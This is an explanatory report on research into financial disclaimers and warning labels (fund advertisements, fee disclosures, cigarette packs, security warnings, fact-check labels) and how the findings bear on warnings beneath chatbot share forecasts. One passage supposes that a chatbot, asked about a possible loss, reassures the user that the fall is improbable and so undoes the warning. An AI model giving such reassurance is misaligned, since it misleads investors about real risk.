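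The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) once prohibited mutual funds from advertising their performance (Palmiter and Taha, 2012, *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising*). It later allowed these advertisements under rules about how funds calculate and present returns. After share prices soared in the late 1990s and then fell sharply, some funds kept advertising their returns from the boom. In 2003 the SEC therefore required funds to give investors access to more recent figures and to warn them that past performance does not guarantee future results. The warning must appear close to the performance figures, in type at least as large as that of the main text. It is meant to keep investors from treating an old return as a forecast.

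Researchers disagree about how much harm there was to prevent, and GAO judged the evidence mixed. It cites research by the fund company Vanguard on funds that ranked in the top fifth over five years. In the next five years, 41% of them ranked in the top two-fifths, compared with the 40% expected by chance. People who bought past winners therefore did about as well as people who chose at random. They could still do worse by paying higher fees or buying after prices had risen, and one study estimated that bad timing cost investors in share funds about 1.6% a year.

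GAO also found only three complaints about misleading fund advertisements among more than 50,000 complaints and inquiries to regulators. This is weak evidence that the advertisements were harmless, because an investor who hoped for 26% and earned 8% has no obvious reason to blame the advertisement.

### What readers take the standard sentence to mean

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested whether the SEC's disclaimer works. According to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*, they recruited more than 500 business, law and undergraduate students at two universities. The students looked at advertisements for funds that had outperformed, then stated how likely they were to invest and what return they expected. CBS News' *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?* reports that some advertisements had no disclaimer and others displayed it with varying prominence.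 Students who saw the disclaimer said they were just as likely to invest as those who saw none, and they expected the same returns.

Mercer and colleagues also tried a stronger disclaimer. It advised readers not to expect the quoted performance to continue, because funds that beat their peers generally fail to do so again, and added that "strong past performance is often a matter of chance". This was much more effective than the standard disclaimer, although it did not completely dissuade the students. The researchers conceded that the students had probably read the advertisements more carefully than someone flipping through a magazine would. That makes the standard disclaimer's failure more convincing, but the stronger one might be less effective in ordinary use.

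In the first experiment in *Fooled by Success* (Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen), 167 people compared two funds with the same average return, one of which had risen steadily every quarter. Half saw the SEC's standard disclaimer, and 81% of those recognised it afterwards. The longer the run of rising returns, the more people preferred the rising fund, and the disclaimer made no detectable difference.

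Johnson and colleagues then asked all the participants what the sentence meant. On a scale from 1 to 9, agreement averaged 7.0 with the reading that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" and only 4.3 with the reading that it is completely irrelevant. Agreement with the SEC's sentence itself averaged 7.5, and seeing it in the advertisement made no detectable difference. Most readers therefore learned nothing new from it. A reader can accept that a good record does not guarantee future returns and still consider it the best reason to buy.

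The warning under a chatbot's answers that it can make mistakes may have the same weakness, because a user can agree with it and still trust a particular forecast. The experiments on fund advertisements suggest this but do not test it.

### Naming a better guide

The standard disclaimer discourages investors from choosing a fund by its past returns but doesn't suggest what to use instead. In *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021) compared it with a disclaimer stating that "some people invest based on past performance" and that "funds with low fees have the highest future results". They call this the social disclaimer because it compares the reader with other investors.

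The researchers recruited 1,600 Americans for three experiments and registered their analysis plans beforehand. Participants chose between a low-fee and a high-fee fund 60 times, with each round representing one month. Both funds earned the real past return of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, plus or minus a random amount that averaged zero. The fee was the only lasting difference, so the cheaper fund was always the better choice. After each round, participants saw what both funds had earned, and their bonus depended on the returns of the funds they chose. They had to confirm that they had read the disclaimer, which then stayed on the screen.

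The table gives the share of choices that went to the cheaper fund.

| Participants and funds | No disclaimer | Standard disclaimer | Social disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had invested in shares, chose between index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | Not tested |
| Had invested in shares, chose between actively managed funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Had never invested in shares, chose between index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

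The standard disclaimer made no detectable difference to these averages. The social disclaimer raised the average by about 12 percentage points among experienced investors and by more than 23 points among people who had never owned shares. The people who had never owned shares then chose almost as well as the experienced investors.

People with low financial literacy chose the expensive fund more often when they saw the standard disclaimer, a harm that the averages don't show. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues suggest that these people may have taken a high price as a sign of quality once they had a reason to distrust past returns. In both experiments with index funds, the standard disclaimer made people respond less to which fund had won the previous round, but on average they did not choose the cheaper fund more often. With actively managed funds, it made people chase the previous winner more.

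Participants could hardly have learned the value of low fees by watching returns. With the index funds, the cheaper fund's advantage was 0.05 percentage points a month, while the random amounts had a standard deviation of 2 points for each fund, or about 2.83 for the gap between them. For the average gap to reach the usual threshold of twice its standard error, an investor would need

(2 × 2.83 / 0.05)² ≈ 12,800 months

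of returns, which is more than 1,000 years. The social disclaimer gave people in one sentence what a lifetime of investing would not have taught them.

The same sentence had much less effect when past returns were more tempting. In *Improved Mutual Fund Investment Choice Architecture*, Newall and Parker had 1,003 Americans choose one of four funds, where funds with higher fees also had higher past returns. The cheapest charged 0.5% a year and had returned 2%, while the most expensive charged 2% and had returned 8%. Participants learned that the funds followed similar strategies, so the cheapest was the best choice. Each participant saw one of four disclaimers.

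| Disclaimer | Chose the cheapest fund | Chose the most expensive fund |
|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence | 12.3% | 43.1% |
| Fees are a permanent loss of wealth | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Fees are the most important factor in performance | 17.9% | 32.7% |
| Social disclaimer | 20.7% | 28.4% |

The social disclaimer worked best, but about four in five people who saw it still did not choose the cheapest fund. In the experiments by Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, about nine in ten choices were right with the same wording. Those participants chose between two funds with similar records, whereas in this test the most expensive fund's displayed past return was four times that of the cheapest. A disclaimer beside the battery forecast in the earlier example would have to counter the appeal of a predicted gain of 12.5% to 25% in three months.

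Newall and Parker repeated the experiment with 761 people and no bonus, to check whether the social disclaimer worked simply by giving participants the answer that earned the bonus. The share choosing the cheapest fund still rose, from 13.2% with the standard sentence to 21.0% with the social disclaimer. In a test with another 754 people, a more careful version that added the words "on average" raised the share from 7.6% to 17.9%, so a disclaimer can be useful without exaggerating.

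Providers can't safely assume that only beginners need a warning, because the experiments differ on who needs help most. In the repeated choices, experienced investors with high financial literacy did best. In Newall and Parker's experiment, more financially literate people were more likely to choose the most expensive fund, and the researchers found no reliable sign that any disclaimer worked better or worse for them. Participants in that experiment made a single choice among funds where high returns always came with high fees, which may have misled people used to comparing funds by performance.

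### Calling past returns irrelevant

In several small experiments, Johnson and colleagues compared the standard sentence with a strong disclaimer meant to convince readers that past returns do not predict future ones. The strong disclaimer cited scientific research that mutual funds "cannot perform any better than luck" and concluded that "their past performance is irrelevant".

In an experiment with 120 people, the average likelihood of buying the advertised fund was 5.7 out of 9 with the strong disclaimer and 6.6 with the standard one. Adding a sentence proposed by the SEC, which said that future performance might be higher or lower than the quoted figures, made no reliable difference. Among 86 university staff, most of whom had invested in funds, the strong disclaimer lowered the likelihood of buying from 5.2 to 4.3. It did not reliably change whether they would ask an adviser to move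 money from their current investments into the fund.

Another 70 people chose between a fund with two years of good returns and a fund with one. Those who saw the standard disclaimer preferred the fund with the longer record, while those who saw the strong one had no clear preference. Both groups also divided an imaginary $1,000 between the funds. On average, people put $604 in the fund with the longer record after seeing the standard disclaimer and $541 after seeing the strong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The samples were small, and several of the positive results only just reached statistical significance. The strong disclaimer seems to reduce people's stated interest in a fund, but the evidence that it would change where they put their money is weaker.

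Naming a better option in a disclaimer may help only if people can act on it immediately. Johnson and colleagues also tested the statement that index funds outperform managed funds in the long run, and it worked no better than the standard sentence. This appears to contradict the success of the social disclaimer, but their participants were rating an advertisement for a single fund and had no index fund to choose. In the experiments with the social disclaimer, the cheaper fund was always on the screen.

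The strong disclaimer is also overstated. GAO cites several studies that found some persistence in fund performance over short periods, and differences in fees produce lasting differences in returns. When Johnson and colleagues asked the university staff how far they would believe an investment adviser who told them that past performance was irrelevant, their answers averaged 53 out of 100.

Taha, one of the researchers behind the original test, asked Financial Advisor why regulators should permit performance figures at all if a good disclosure gets people to disregard them. Palmiter and Taha want the SEC to at least require a stronger warning, and to consider banning performance advertisements again. A company that attaches "this forecast is worthless" to its own chatbot's share forecasts would also face the question of why it publishes them.

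### Putting costs and losses in money

Investors may also underestimate a fee because it looks small as a percentage. In a second set of experiments, Newall and Parker presented fees as the total cost in dollars over ten years on an investment of $1,000. If a fund earns 10% a year before fees and charges 2%, the investor keeps about 8%. They calculated the cost by comparing the two growth rates:

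$1,000 × 1.10¹⁰ − $1,000 × 1.08¹⁰ = $2,594 − $2,159 = $435

About 1,000 people, half of whom had invested in shares before, made choices with both versions of the fees. The dollar figures helped most when the most expensive fund had a past return of 16%, which brought its ten-year cost to $822. Among the experienced investors, the proportion choosing that fund fell from 67.9% to 38.5%, and the proportion choosing the cheapest rose from 3.6% to 11.3%. Everyone saw the standard disclaimer, so this improvement was in addition to any effect the disclaimer had.

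Showing fees in dollars does not always help. In *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2006) had people divide $10,000 among four funds that all tracked the S&P 500. Newall and Parker report that participants on Harvard's staff paid an average of $456 in fees. Converting the percentages into dollars lowered this only to $432, and the lowest possible amount was $310. Newall and Parker also cite an experiment in which dollar figures backfired when the fee was only $10–$15. A small sum may reassure people more than a percentage does.

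Evidence from payday lending supports showing people how costs add up over time. Bertrand and Morse (2011), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, ran a field experiment with a US chain of payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans until the borrower's next payday. Showing some customers how the dollar fees accumulate when a loan runs over several pay periods reduced their use of payday loans by about a tenth over the next four months. These were real loans, whereas most participants in the fund experiments had little or nothing at stake. The result may apply less well to share purchases, because nobody knows in advance what they will cost or earn, whereas a lender knows what a loan will cost.

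Since 2018, European regulators have instead required firms that sell contracts for difference (CFDs) to the public in the European Union to publish the percentage of their retail accounts that lose money. CFDs are bets on the movement of a price, usually with leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. Customers are unlikely to know this percentage already, and they can use it to compare firms. However, regulators introduced the warning together with limits on leverage and other protections, so a later fall in trading or losses would not show how much the percentage contributed. People who think they trade better than average may also ignore the percentage because it describes what happened to other customers.

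### Trusting a forecast less without changing the decision

Company forecasts resemble AI market forecasts more closely than past fund returns do. In the United States, companies often add cautionary disclaimers to statements about their prospects, partly because this gives them some legal protection from lawsuits. *Disclaiming the Future* (Asay and Hales, 2017) tested whether these disclaimers affect how ordinary investors value a company.

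The finance magazine CFO describes the first experiment, in which 241 people valued the shares of a fictional drinks company on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a press release that reported disappointing results but gave reasons to expect improvement. Half of them also saw a 120-word disclaimer that warned against placing "undue reliance" on the forecasts. This group rated the press release's reliability at 4.86 out of 7, compared with 5.36 in the other group, but both groups lowered their valuations by roughly the same amount. The research also found that people valued the company markedly higher when the press release included optimistic forecasts than when it left them out, so the disclaimer did little to stop the forecasts from influencing readers.

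Asay and Hales suggest that investors have trouble turning such a warning into a different valuation. This is understandable, since a general warning doesn't indicate how far to adjust. A user who sees "AI can make mistakes" beside a forecast of £9 to £10 has the same difficulty. The notice gives them no basis for choosing between lowering their estimate to £8.50 and keeping it at £9.50.

In the second experiment, 200 people imagined that they had bought more shares because of the press release and then lost money. When they learned that managers had known the forecasts were false or misleading, they rated how much they deserved compensation at an average of 3.86 out of 7 if the press release had carried a disclaimer and 4.35 if it had not. The disclaimer made people feel less entitled to compensation, even though a similar disclaimer had little effect on valuations.

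The difference between ratings and decisions also helps explain why studies disagree about disclaimers. Lee, Yun and Haley (2013), in *Effects of mutual fund advertising disclosures on investor information processing and decision-making*, found that mandatory disclosures made people perceive more risk, recall more and see the advertising as more responsible. The disclosures worked if success means raising perceived risk, but people can perceive more risk and still invest. A company that appears responsible may even gain customers from its warning.

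Green and a co-author reached a much more negative conclusion after reviewing 18 experiments on disclaimers that governments require in advertising. The disclaimers increased confusion in all 18, and they were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that examined perceptions, attitudes or decisions. This fits the repeated failure of the standard fund disclaimer. It doesn't rule out better wording, because researchers devised the social disclaimer and no government required it.

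### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclaimers that warn about an adviser's motives can make the advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When the researchers disclosed this conflict, the advisers exaggerated more. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

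The researchers suggested two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may feel freer to give biased advice once their clients have been warned, or they may raise their figures because they expect clients to discount them. A chatbot won't necessarily do either, but the people who decide what it promotes might. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, where researchers set the promotion themselves, disclosing a bank's financial interest had no detectable effect on investors' choices.

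Disclosing a conflict of interest can also increase trust. Taha and Petrocelli, in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, point out that clients may take the disclosure as a sign that an adviser is honest. They tested adding a statement that the law requires the disclosure, which would give clients less reason to credit the adviser's honesty. A chatbot that says "I may earn a commission from this" might also gain trust if users mistake the disclosure for a sign of honesty.

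### Three disclaimers for one share forecast

The wordings that changed people's choices gave them information they lacked, described a cost large enough to matter, or offered a better way to choose. The experiments do not fully separate the effects of these features. The social disclaimer combines a fact about fees with a comparison to other investors, and the sentence about fees alone produced part of its effect. Mentioning fees was not enough by itself, since describing them as a permanent loss did not reliably help.

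In the battery example, the chatbot forecasts that the price will rise from £8 to between £9 and £10, and suggests investing £3,000 now and selling if the price falls to £7. Each disclaimer below applies one lesson from the experiments to that answer.

| What it adds | Disclaimer |
|---|---|
| New information | "In a ten-month test, chatbots' share picks from simple questions did not reliably beat the market. You have no right to compensation if this forecast is wrong." |
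| A loss in money | "If the price falls to £7, the £3,000 you invest now will be worth £2,625. If it falls suddenly, you may have to sell for less." |
| A better guide | "Some people buy a share because its forecast looks good, but a low-cost fund that holds hundreds of companies is usually less risky. Compare one before you buy." |

The first version draws on the Spanish regulator's test and corrects the common mistake about compensation. But it would need updating as models change, and its sentence about compensation would be wrong for some authorised services. It also doesn't tell the user what to do instead, the weakness that Weiss-Cohen and colleagues identified in the standard fund disclaimer.

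The second version is not boilerplate, because it changes with the forecast. At £8 each, £3,000 buys 375 shares, which would be worth £2,625 at £7. The £375 loss might look acceptable beside a forecast gain of £375 to £750, and the disclaimer could then encourage the purchase, much as a $10 fee reassures investors. A larger fall would look more alarming, but a chatbot that always displayed the worst case would also frighten people away from sensible investments. Choosing a fair figure requires estimating how likely each loss is.

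The third version is modelled on the social disclaimer and is probably the most promising for someone with little experience. It names something the user can do, and the chatbot could show a suitable fund beside the share for immediate comparison. However, its claim is about risk, whereas the social disclaimer's was about higher returns, and some people will accept more risk for the chance of a bigger gain. A provider that wants to avoid giving financial advice may also hesitate to suggest an alternative investment.

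No evidence from AI forecasts supports any of these versions. The fund experiments had a clear right answer because the funds differed only in their fees. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues warn against applying the low-fee rule to funds that hold different kinds of assets. With individual shares, nobody can identify the better purchase as confidently, and a chatbot's forecasts vary more in quality than a rule about past returns does. An investor who ignores a fund's past returns usually loses little, but ignoring all of a chatbot's recommendations can be costly.

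Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can also discuss its own disclaimer. A user who reads the second version might ask whether a fall to £7 is likely. The chatbot could give reasons to take the risk seriously, or it could say that demand for batteries is strong and the fall is improbable. The reassuring reply might undo even a well-worded warning.

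## Placing and repeating a warning: what warning-label research shows

Even a well-worded disclaimer has no effect on people who don't read it. In the experiments where a sentence about low fees improved investors' choices, participants had to confirm that they had read it. Chatbot users don't have to confirm that they have read a disclaimer, and regular users may see the same one hundreds of times. Researchers have studied how well warnings work under such conditions on products, on computers and beside false news. Only one study in this section, a small pilot on finance, medicine and AI, tested anything close to a disclaimer on an AI market forecast.

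### The steps between a warning and a decision

Warning researchers often use the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, which Wogalter (2002) presents as a sequence of steps. A source, such as a chatbot's provider, sends a warning through a channel, such as a line of text on a screen. The recipient must pay attention to the warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act on it before it changes their behaviour. According to *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, getting someone's attention means first drawing their eye, then holding it long enough for them to take in the message. The user must also judge that a disclaimer is relevant to the forecast on the screen.

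Losses at each step multiply. Suppose 60% of users notice a warning beside the battery forecast, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those believe it and think it applies to this forecast, and 50% of those act on it. The share of users who act is

0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.168

or about 17%, even though at least half of the users passed every step. If larger type raised the share who notice from 60% to 90%, the result would rise to about 25%. That assumes the extra readers are as likely as the others to understand, believe and act. People who overlook small print may also care less about what it says, in which case the gain would be smaller.

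### What labels achieve at each step

The largest body of evidence on warning labels covers consumer products such as tobacco and alcohol. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues, 2017) combines 243 measured effects from 66 articles. It separates labels that ask people to cut down or stop from labels that explain how to use a product safely. The table gives the average correlation between the label and each outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

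| Outcome | Labels asking people to cut down or stop | Labels on safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Understanding | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Recall | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Judgement | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Behaviour | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Labels with an instruction to stop affect behaviour about half as strongly as they affect understanding. If half of participants comply overall, a correlation of 0.18 between label and compliance is equivalent to about 59% complying with the label and 41% without it. This effect is useful, but testing only understanding would have suggested a much larger one.

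Safe-use labels affect behaviour more than they affect attention, which is odd if people have to notice a label before it can change what they do. This may be partly because different studies measured different outcomes for different products. People may also find it easier to follow an instruction if they can keep using the product. Users who follow "Do not rely on this forecast" have to give up something they wanted, but they can follow "Check today's price and the company's latest results before you buy" and still use the forecast, more carefully. Nobody has shown that this difference applies to forecasts, but it is a reason to prefer a specific instruction.

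Warnings about specific harms also seem to work better than warnings about general ones, and an error notice doesn't mention any harm. UNC Lineberger's *E-cigarette warnings lower vaping interest and raise quit intentions* describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which warnings about particular health harms were generally more effective than warnings about addiction.

### Pictures on cigarette packs

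Pictorial cigarette warnings are among the better-tested warnings that work. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina to one of eight warnings for four weeks. Smokers brought an eight-day supply of cigarettes to weekly visits, where staff put the warnings on the packs as stickers. Four were text warnings already in use in the United States, and went on the side of the pack. The other four combined text with a picture of the harm smoking causes, and covered the top half of the front and back. Both groups received new stickers, so the novelty of a sticker could not explain a difference between them.

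During the trial, 40% of smokers with pictorial warnings stopped smoking for at least a day in an attempt to quit, compared with 34% of those with text warnings. At the end, 5.7% of the pictorial group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. Smokers reported their own quitting and could see which kind of warning they had, so some may have exaggerated. But they lived with the warnings for a month and reported what they did, and few tests of disclaimers follow people's behaviour for that long.

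Smokers in the pictorial group felt more fear, thought more about the harms and talked more about quitting. But Brewer and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how likely smokers thought harm was, so the pictures did not work by convincing them that smoking was more dangerous than they had thought. A warning can apparently change behaviour by bringing a familiar risk to mind at the right moment, without first changing beliefs as in the chain model.

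Most of the young investors in the FCA's July survey already knew that AI can be inaccurate, but reminding them just before a purchase might still help. Cigarette warnings are an imperfect comparison, though, because every cigarette is harmful, while some forecasts are worth following.

A longer trial had less favourable results. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions*, studied 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, participants bought cigarettes from the study's website in ordinary American packs, blank packs or packs with graphic warnings. The graphic warnings made smokers think about quitting more often but had no detectable effect on how much they smoked. At the end, 5.5% of the graphic-warning group had gone 30 days without a cigarette, compared with 4.7% of the ordinary-pack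 group.

With fewer than 120 people in each of those groups, the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one Brewer and colleagues found. Many participants also got some of their cigarettes elsewhere. The trial is still a good reason not to judge a disclaimer by whether users say it made them think.

### How attention fades

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015) point out in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* that someone who smokes a pack a day has about 600 chances a month to see the warning on it. A test that shows the warning once is a poor guide to its effect after that many viewings.

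Changing the warning can restore some attention. *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs* compares Britain, which introduced new warnings and standardised packs together, with Norway, which standardised its packs but kept its old warnings. British smokers responded more strongly to the new warnings at first. Their response had weakened about two years later but was still stronger than before the change. Norwegian smokers noticed and thought about the warnings less after their packs changed.

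Researchers can study repetition more closely with computer warnings because they can count how often people see them. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains for *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* and found that activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a security warning. The drop was smaller when the warning's appearance changed.

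Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, then tested whether this affects what people do. For three weeks, students chose and installed three apps each weekday on their own Android phones, from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told students to reject any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data, and students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they began. The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 71 warnings each.

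At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. Nothing bad happened to students in either group when they ignored a warning. Learning this may have made them less cautious, but it can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups.

The researchers' statistical model shows how quickly small losses add up. With a fixed appearance, each further warning lowered the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7%. The odds began at roughly 8 to 1, so after 71 warnings they would be about

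8 × 0.973⁷¹ ≈ 1.15

or 1.15 to 1, which means rejecting about 53% of risky apps. (This leaves out the partial recovery described below.) With a changing appearance, each warning lowered the odds by only about 1.2%. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day sees the line beneath its answers 71 times in about a week. The line might lose its effect faster than the app warnings did, because the students had to accept or reject each warning, while a chatbot user can simply carry on typing.

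The wording of the fixed warnings sometimes varied, since each app asked for different permissions. Students became less likely to heed them even though the content was new and sometimes alarming. Vance and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. A disclaimer that calculates the user's possible loss on the battery shares could therefore go unread if it appears in the same grey type and place as the earlier general notice.

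Showing warnings less often should help. In both experiments by Vance and colleagues, people's responses partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to offset the overall decline. *Safety Nudges*, the study of warnings inside chatbot windows, recommends limiting redundant warnings and prioritizing the most consequential ones. Its participants saw the warnings for only about a week, which is too short to tell whether they would keep paying attention once the novelty wore off.

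Even a rare warning may be less effective if it looks like other notifications. In *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, Kirwan, Anderson and colleagues investigated whether people who get used to frequent, harmless notifications also tune out infrequent security warnings. If they do, users who have dismissed dozens of boxes about new features may tune out a chatbot's first warning about a share purchase if it looks similar.

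### Labels on false news

Warnings about particular news stories have worked better than general warnings about AI could be expected to, because they identify which stories to doubt. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) summarises 21 experiments by Martel and Rand with 14,133 Americans. Compared with no labels, labels from fact-checkers lowered belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.6%. Among people who distrusted fact-checkers, belief still fell by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

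Results from real social media are more mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites an analysis of Twitter in which warning labels had no overall effect on how people interacted with posts, although labels that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. People scrolling through a feed may pay less attention than study participants rating headlines one at a time.

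Labelling some false headlines can also make people more willing to share false headlines that have no label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked 1,568 people which of 16 true and 16 false headlines they would consider sharing. People who saw no labels would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. Another group saw "FALSE" stamped on 12 of the 16 false headlines. They would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

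Even careful readers can show this implied truth effect. Readers were told in the instructions that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and that only those they found false would be stamped. That left 20 headlines without a stamp, 16 true and 4 false, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% for all the headlines in the study. Readers were right to trust the unstamped headlines more on average, but they also trusted the four false ones more.

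A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 true headlines. The eight unstamped headlines were evenly split between true and false, so readers could no longer infer anything from a missing stamp. The implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

The stamps still did more good than harm in this experiment. People who saw only "FALSE" stamps would share 21.1% of the false headlines overall (0.75 × 16.1% for stamped headlines + 0.25 × 36.2% for unstamped ones), compared with 29.8% when there were no stamps. If the sharing rates for stamped and unstamped headlines stayed the same, the benefit would disappear once fact-checkers stamped fewer than about 32% of the false headlines. Readers who knew that fact-checkers had checked so few headlines should be less reassured by a missing stamp, but they may not know. In an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, with a subtler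 label and smaller effects, 21.5% of the people asked thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

### When only some forecasts carry a warning

Models add warnings to some answers and not others, so users may conclude that forecasts without a warning are more reliable. Whether they are right depends on how the provider decides which forecasts get one. Suppose 60 of a chatbot's 100 forecasts are sound, and its provider attaches a warning to 30 of the 100. If all 30 warnings go on unsound forecasts, 60 of the remaining 70 are sound, or about 86%. If the provider places the warnings at random, about 60% of the remaining forecasts are sound, the same share as in the full set.

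| How the provider picks the 30 forecasts | Sound forecasts with a warning | Unsound forecasts with a warning | Share of the other 70 that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check that detects most unsound forecasts | 5 | 25 | 79% |
| A filter that reacts to words such as "buy" | 18 | 12 | 60% |

Users can reasonably put more trust in a forecast without a warning under the good check, but not under the word filter, because the forecasts it leaves without warnings are no better than average. Users who assume that someone has vetted those forecasts will rely on them too much. A conversation that drifts from general questions into personal guidance, as BlackRock's researchers described, could easily produce a forecast that the filter leaves without a warning.

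Labels based on who made something, rather than on whether it is right, can lead people to believe false claims and doubt true ones. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more receptive to false claims beside human-made images and more sceptical of true claims beside labelled AI images. An "AI forecast" label might likewise lead an investor to trust a worse tip from a person on social media, though nobody has tested this with financial forecasts.

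The "TRUE" stamps suggest that marking the status of every forecast would be a partial remedy. A provider can't certify in advance that shares will reach £9, but it can state that nobody has checked a forecast, or that it checked the current price at a certain time. However, users might take a verified price as evidence that the forecast based on it is sound.

### The same line under every answer

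Putting the same warning under every answer avoids the implied truth effect, because no answer lacks one, but it also removes the contrast that can make a label matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles and told them that AI or a person had written each one. The AI label lowered trust only when people believed the profiles were a mixture of both. In a chat window, every answer comes from AI, and users know that before they read the warning.

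The error notice in the invented example, "AI can make mistakes. Check important information," probably fails at different steps from a cigarette warning. It is easy to understand, and most users already believe it. But they soon stop noticing it, and they can't tell from it whether a given forecast is wrong or what to check. Making the notice bigger would address only the lack of attention.

A provider could keep the general disclaimer and add a separate warning only to answers that propose a trade. That warning could appear in a different place, vary in appearance and tell the user to look up the latest price before investing the £3,000. It would need to appear reliably on those answers, or users might take its absence as approval. Vance and colleagues followed their students for only three weeks, so users might eventually stop noticing even a changing warning.

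### Before or after the forecast

The best evidence on placement comes from corrections to false news. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) had people rate the accuracy of 36 headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" label before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after rating it. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without labels. People who had seen the labels after rating made 25.3% fewer errors than people who had never seen them, and those who had seen them alongside the headlines made 8.6% fewer. Labels shown before the headlines had little or no effect.

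The advantage of late labels may not carry over to financial disclaimers, because the labels gave people feedback on a judgement they had just made, while "This is not financial advice" does not tell anyone whether their judgement was right. Brashier and colleagues also measured what people remembered a week later, by which time a chatbot user may already have bought the shares. A closer equivalent to the late labels would be a message at the end of March telling the user that the battery shares had missed the forecast price, which might teach them something before they ask for the next forecast.

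*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested disclaimer placement more directly, but it is a weak pilot study. Its 52 respondents, mostly young and highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings for short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. The finance disclaimer read "This is general information, not financial advice." Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

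The average rating of the disclaimer's influence was 3.23 for ordinary type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Respondents still gave a rating of 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer, so the question measures very little. Todkar also suggests that people overlooked the banner on paragraphs about AI, partly because its rating was 3.11, compared with 3.12 for AI paragraphs without a disclaimer, but a gap of 0.01 is too small to support this. The finance paragraphs contained only general information, and nobody had to make an investment decision.

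People can also misremember whether they saw a warning. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of the 509 people who chatted without an AI label (29.5%) later said they had seen one. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users say they saw its disclaimer, and 30% of people who were shown no disclaimer say the same. If users who missed the disclaimer also misremember at that 30% rate, the share who actually noticed it is (60 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 43%.

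## Adding a general warning to a chatbot's answers: results of experiments

Nobody has yet published usable results from an experiment that randomly adds a disclaimer to AI market forecasts. Jonaityte (2026) describes the closest attempt in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*. In February 2026, 403 people saw the same recommended split between cash, bonds and shares, then set their own split with sliders. Some of them, chosen at random, also saw a short disclaimer about the recommendation's limits. However, Jonaityte calls the results in the draft "simulated placeholders", so they are not evidence of what anyone did. The experiment was mainly planned to compare a bank's digital adviser with an independent one, and the disclaimer was a secondary question.

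Other experiments on AI investment advice tested changes other than a general warning. Choi and colleagues varied the suggested pension portfolio and its explanation, and Greubel and colleagues told some investors that a bank stood to gain from their choice. Evidence on general warnings has to come from experiments on other subjects, including medical diagnoses, logic questions and guesses at the number of beans in a jar.

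### A verdict that rests on three studies

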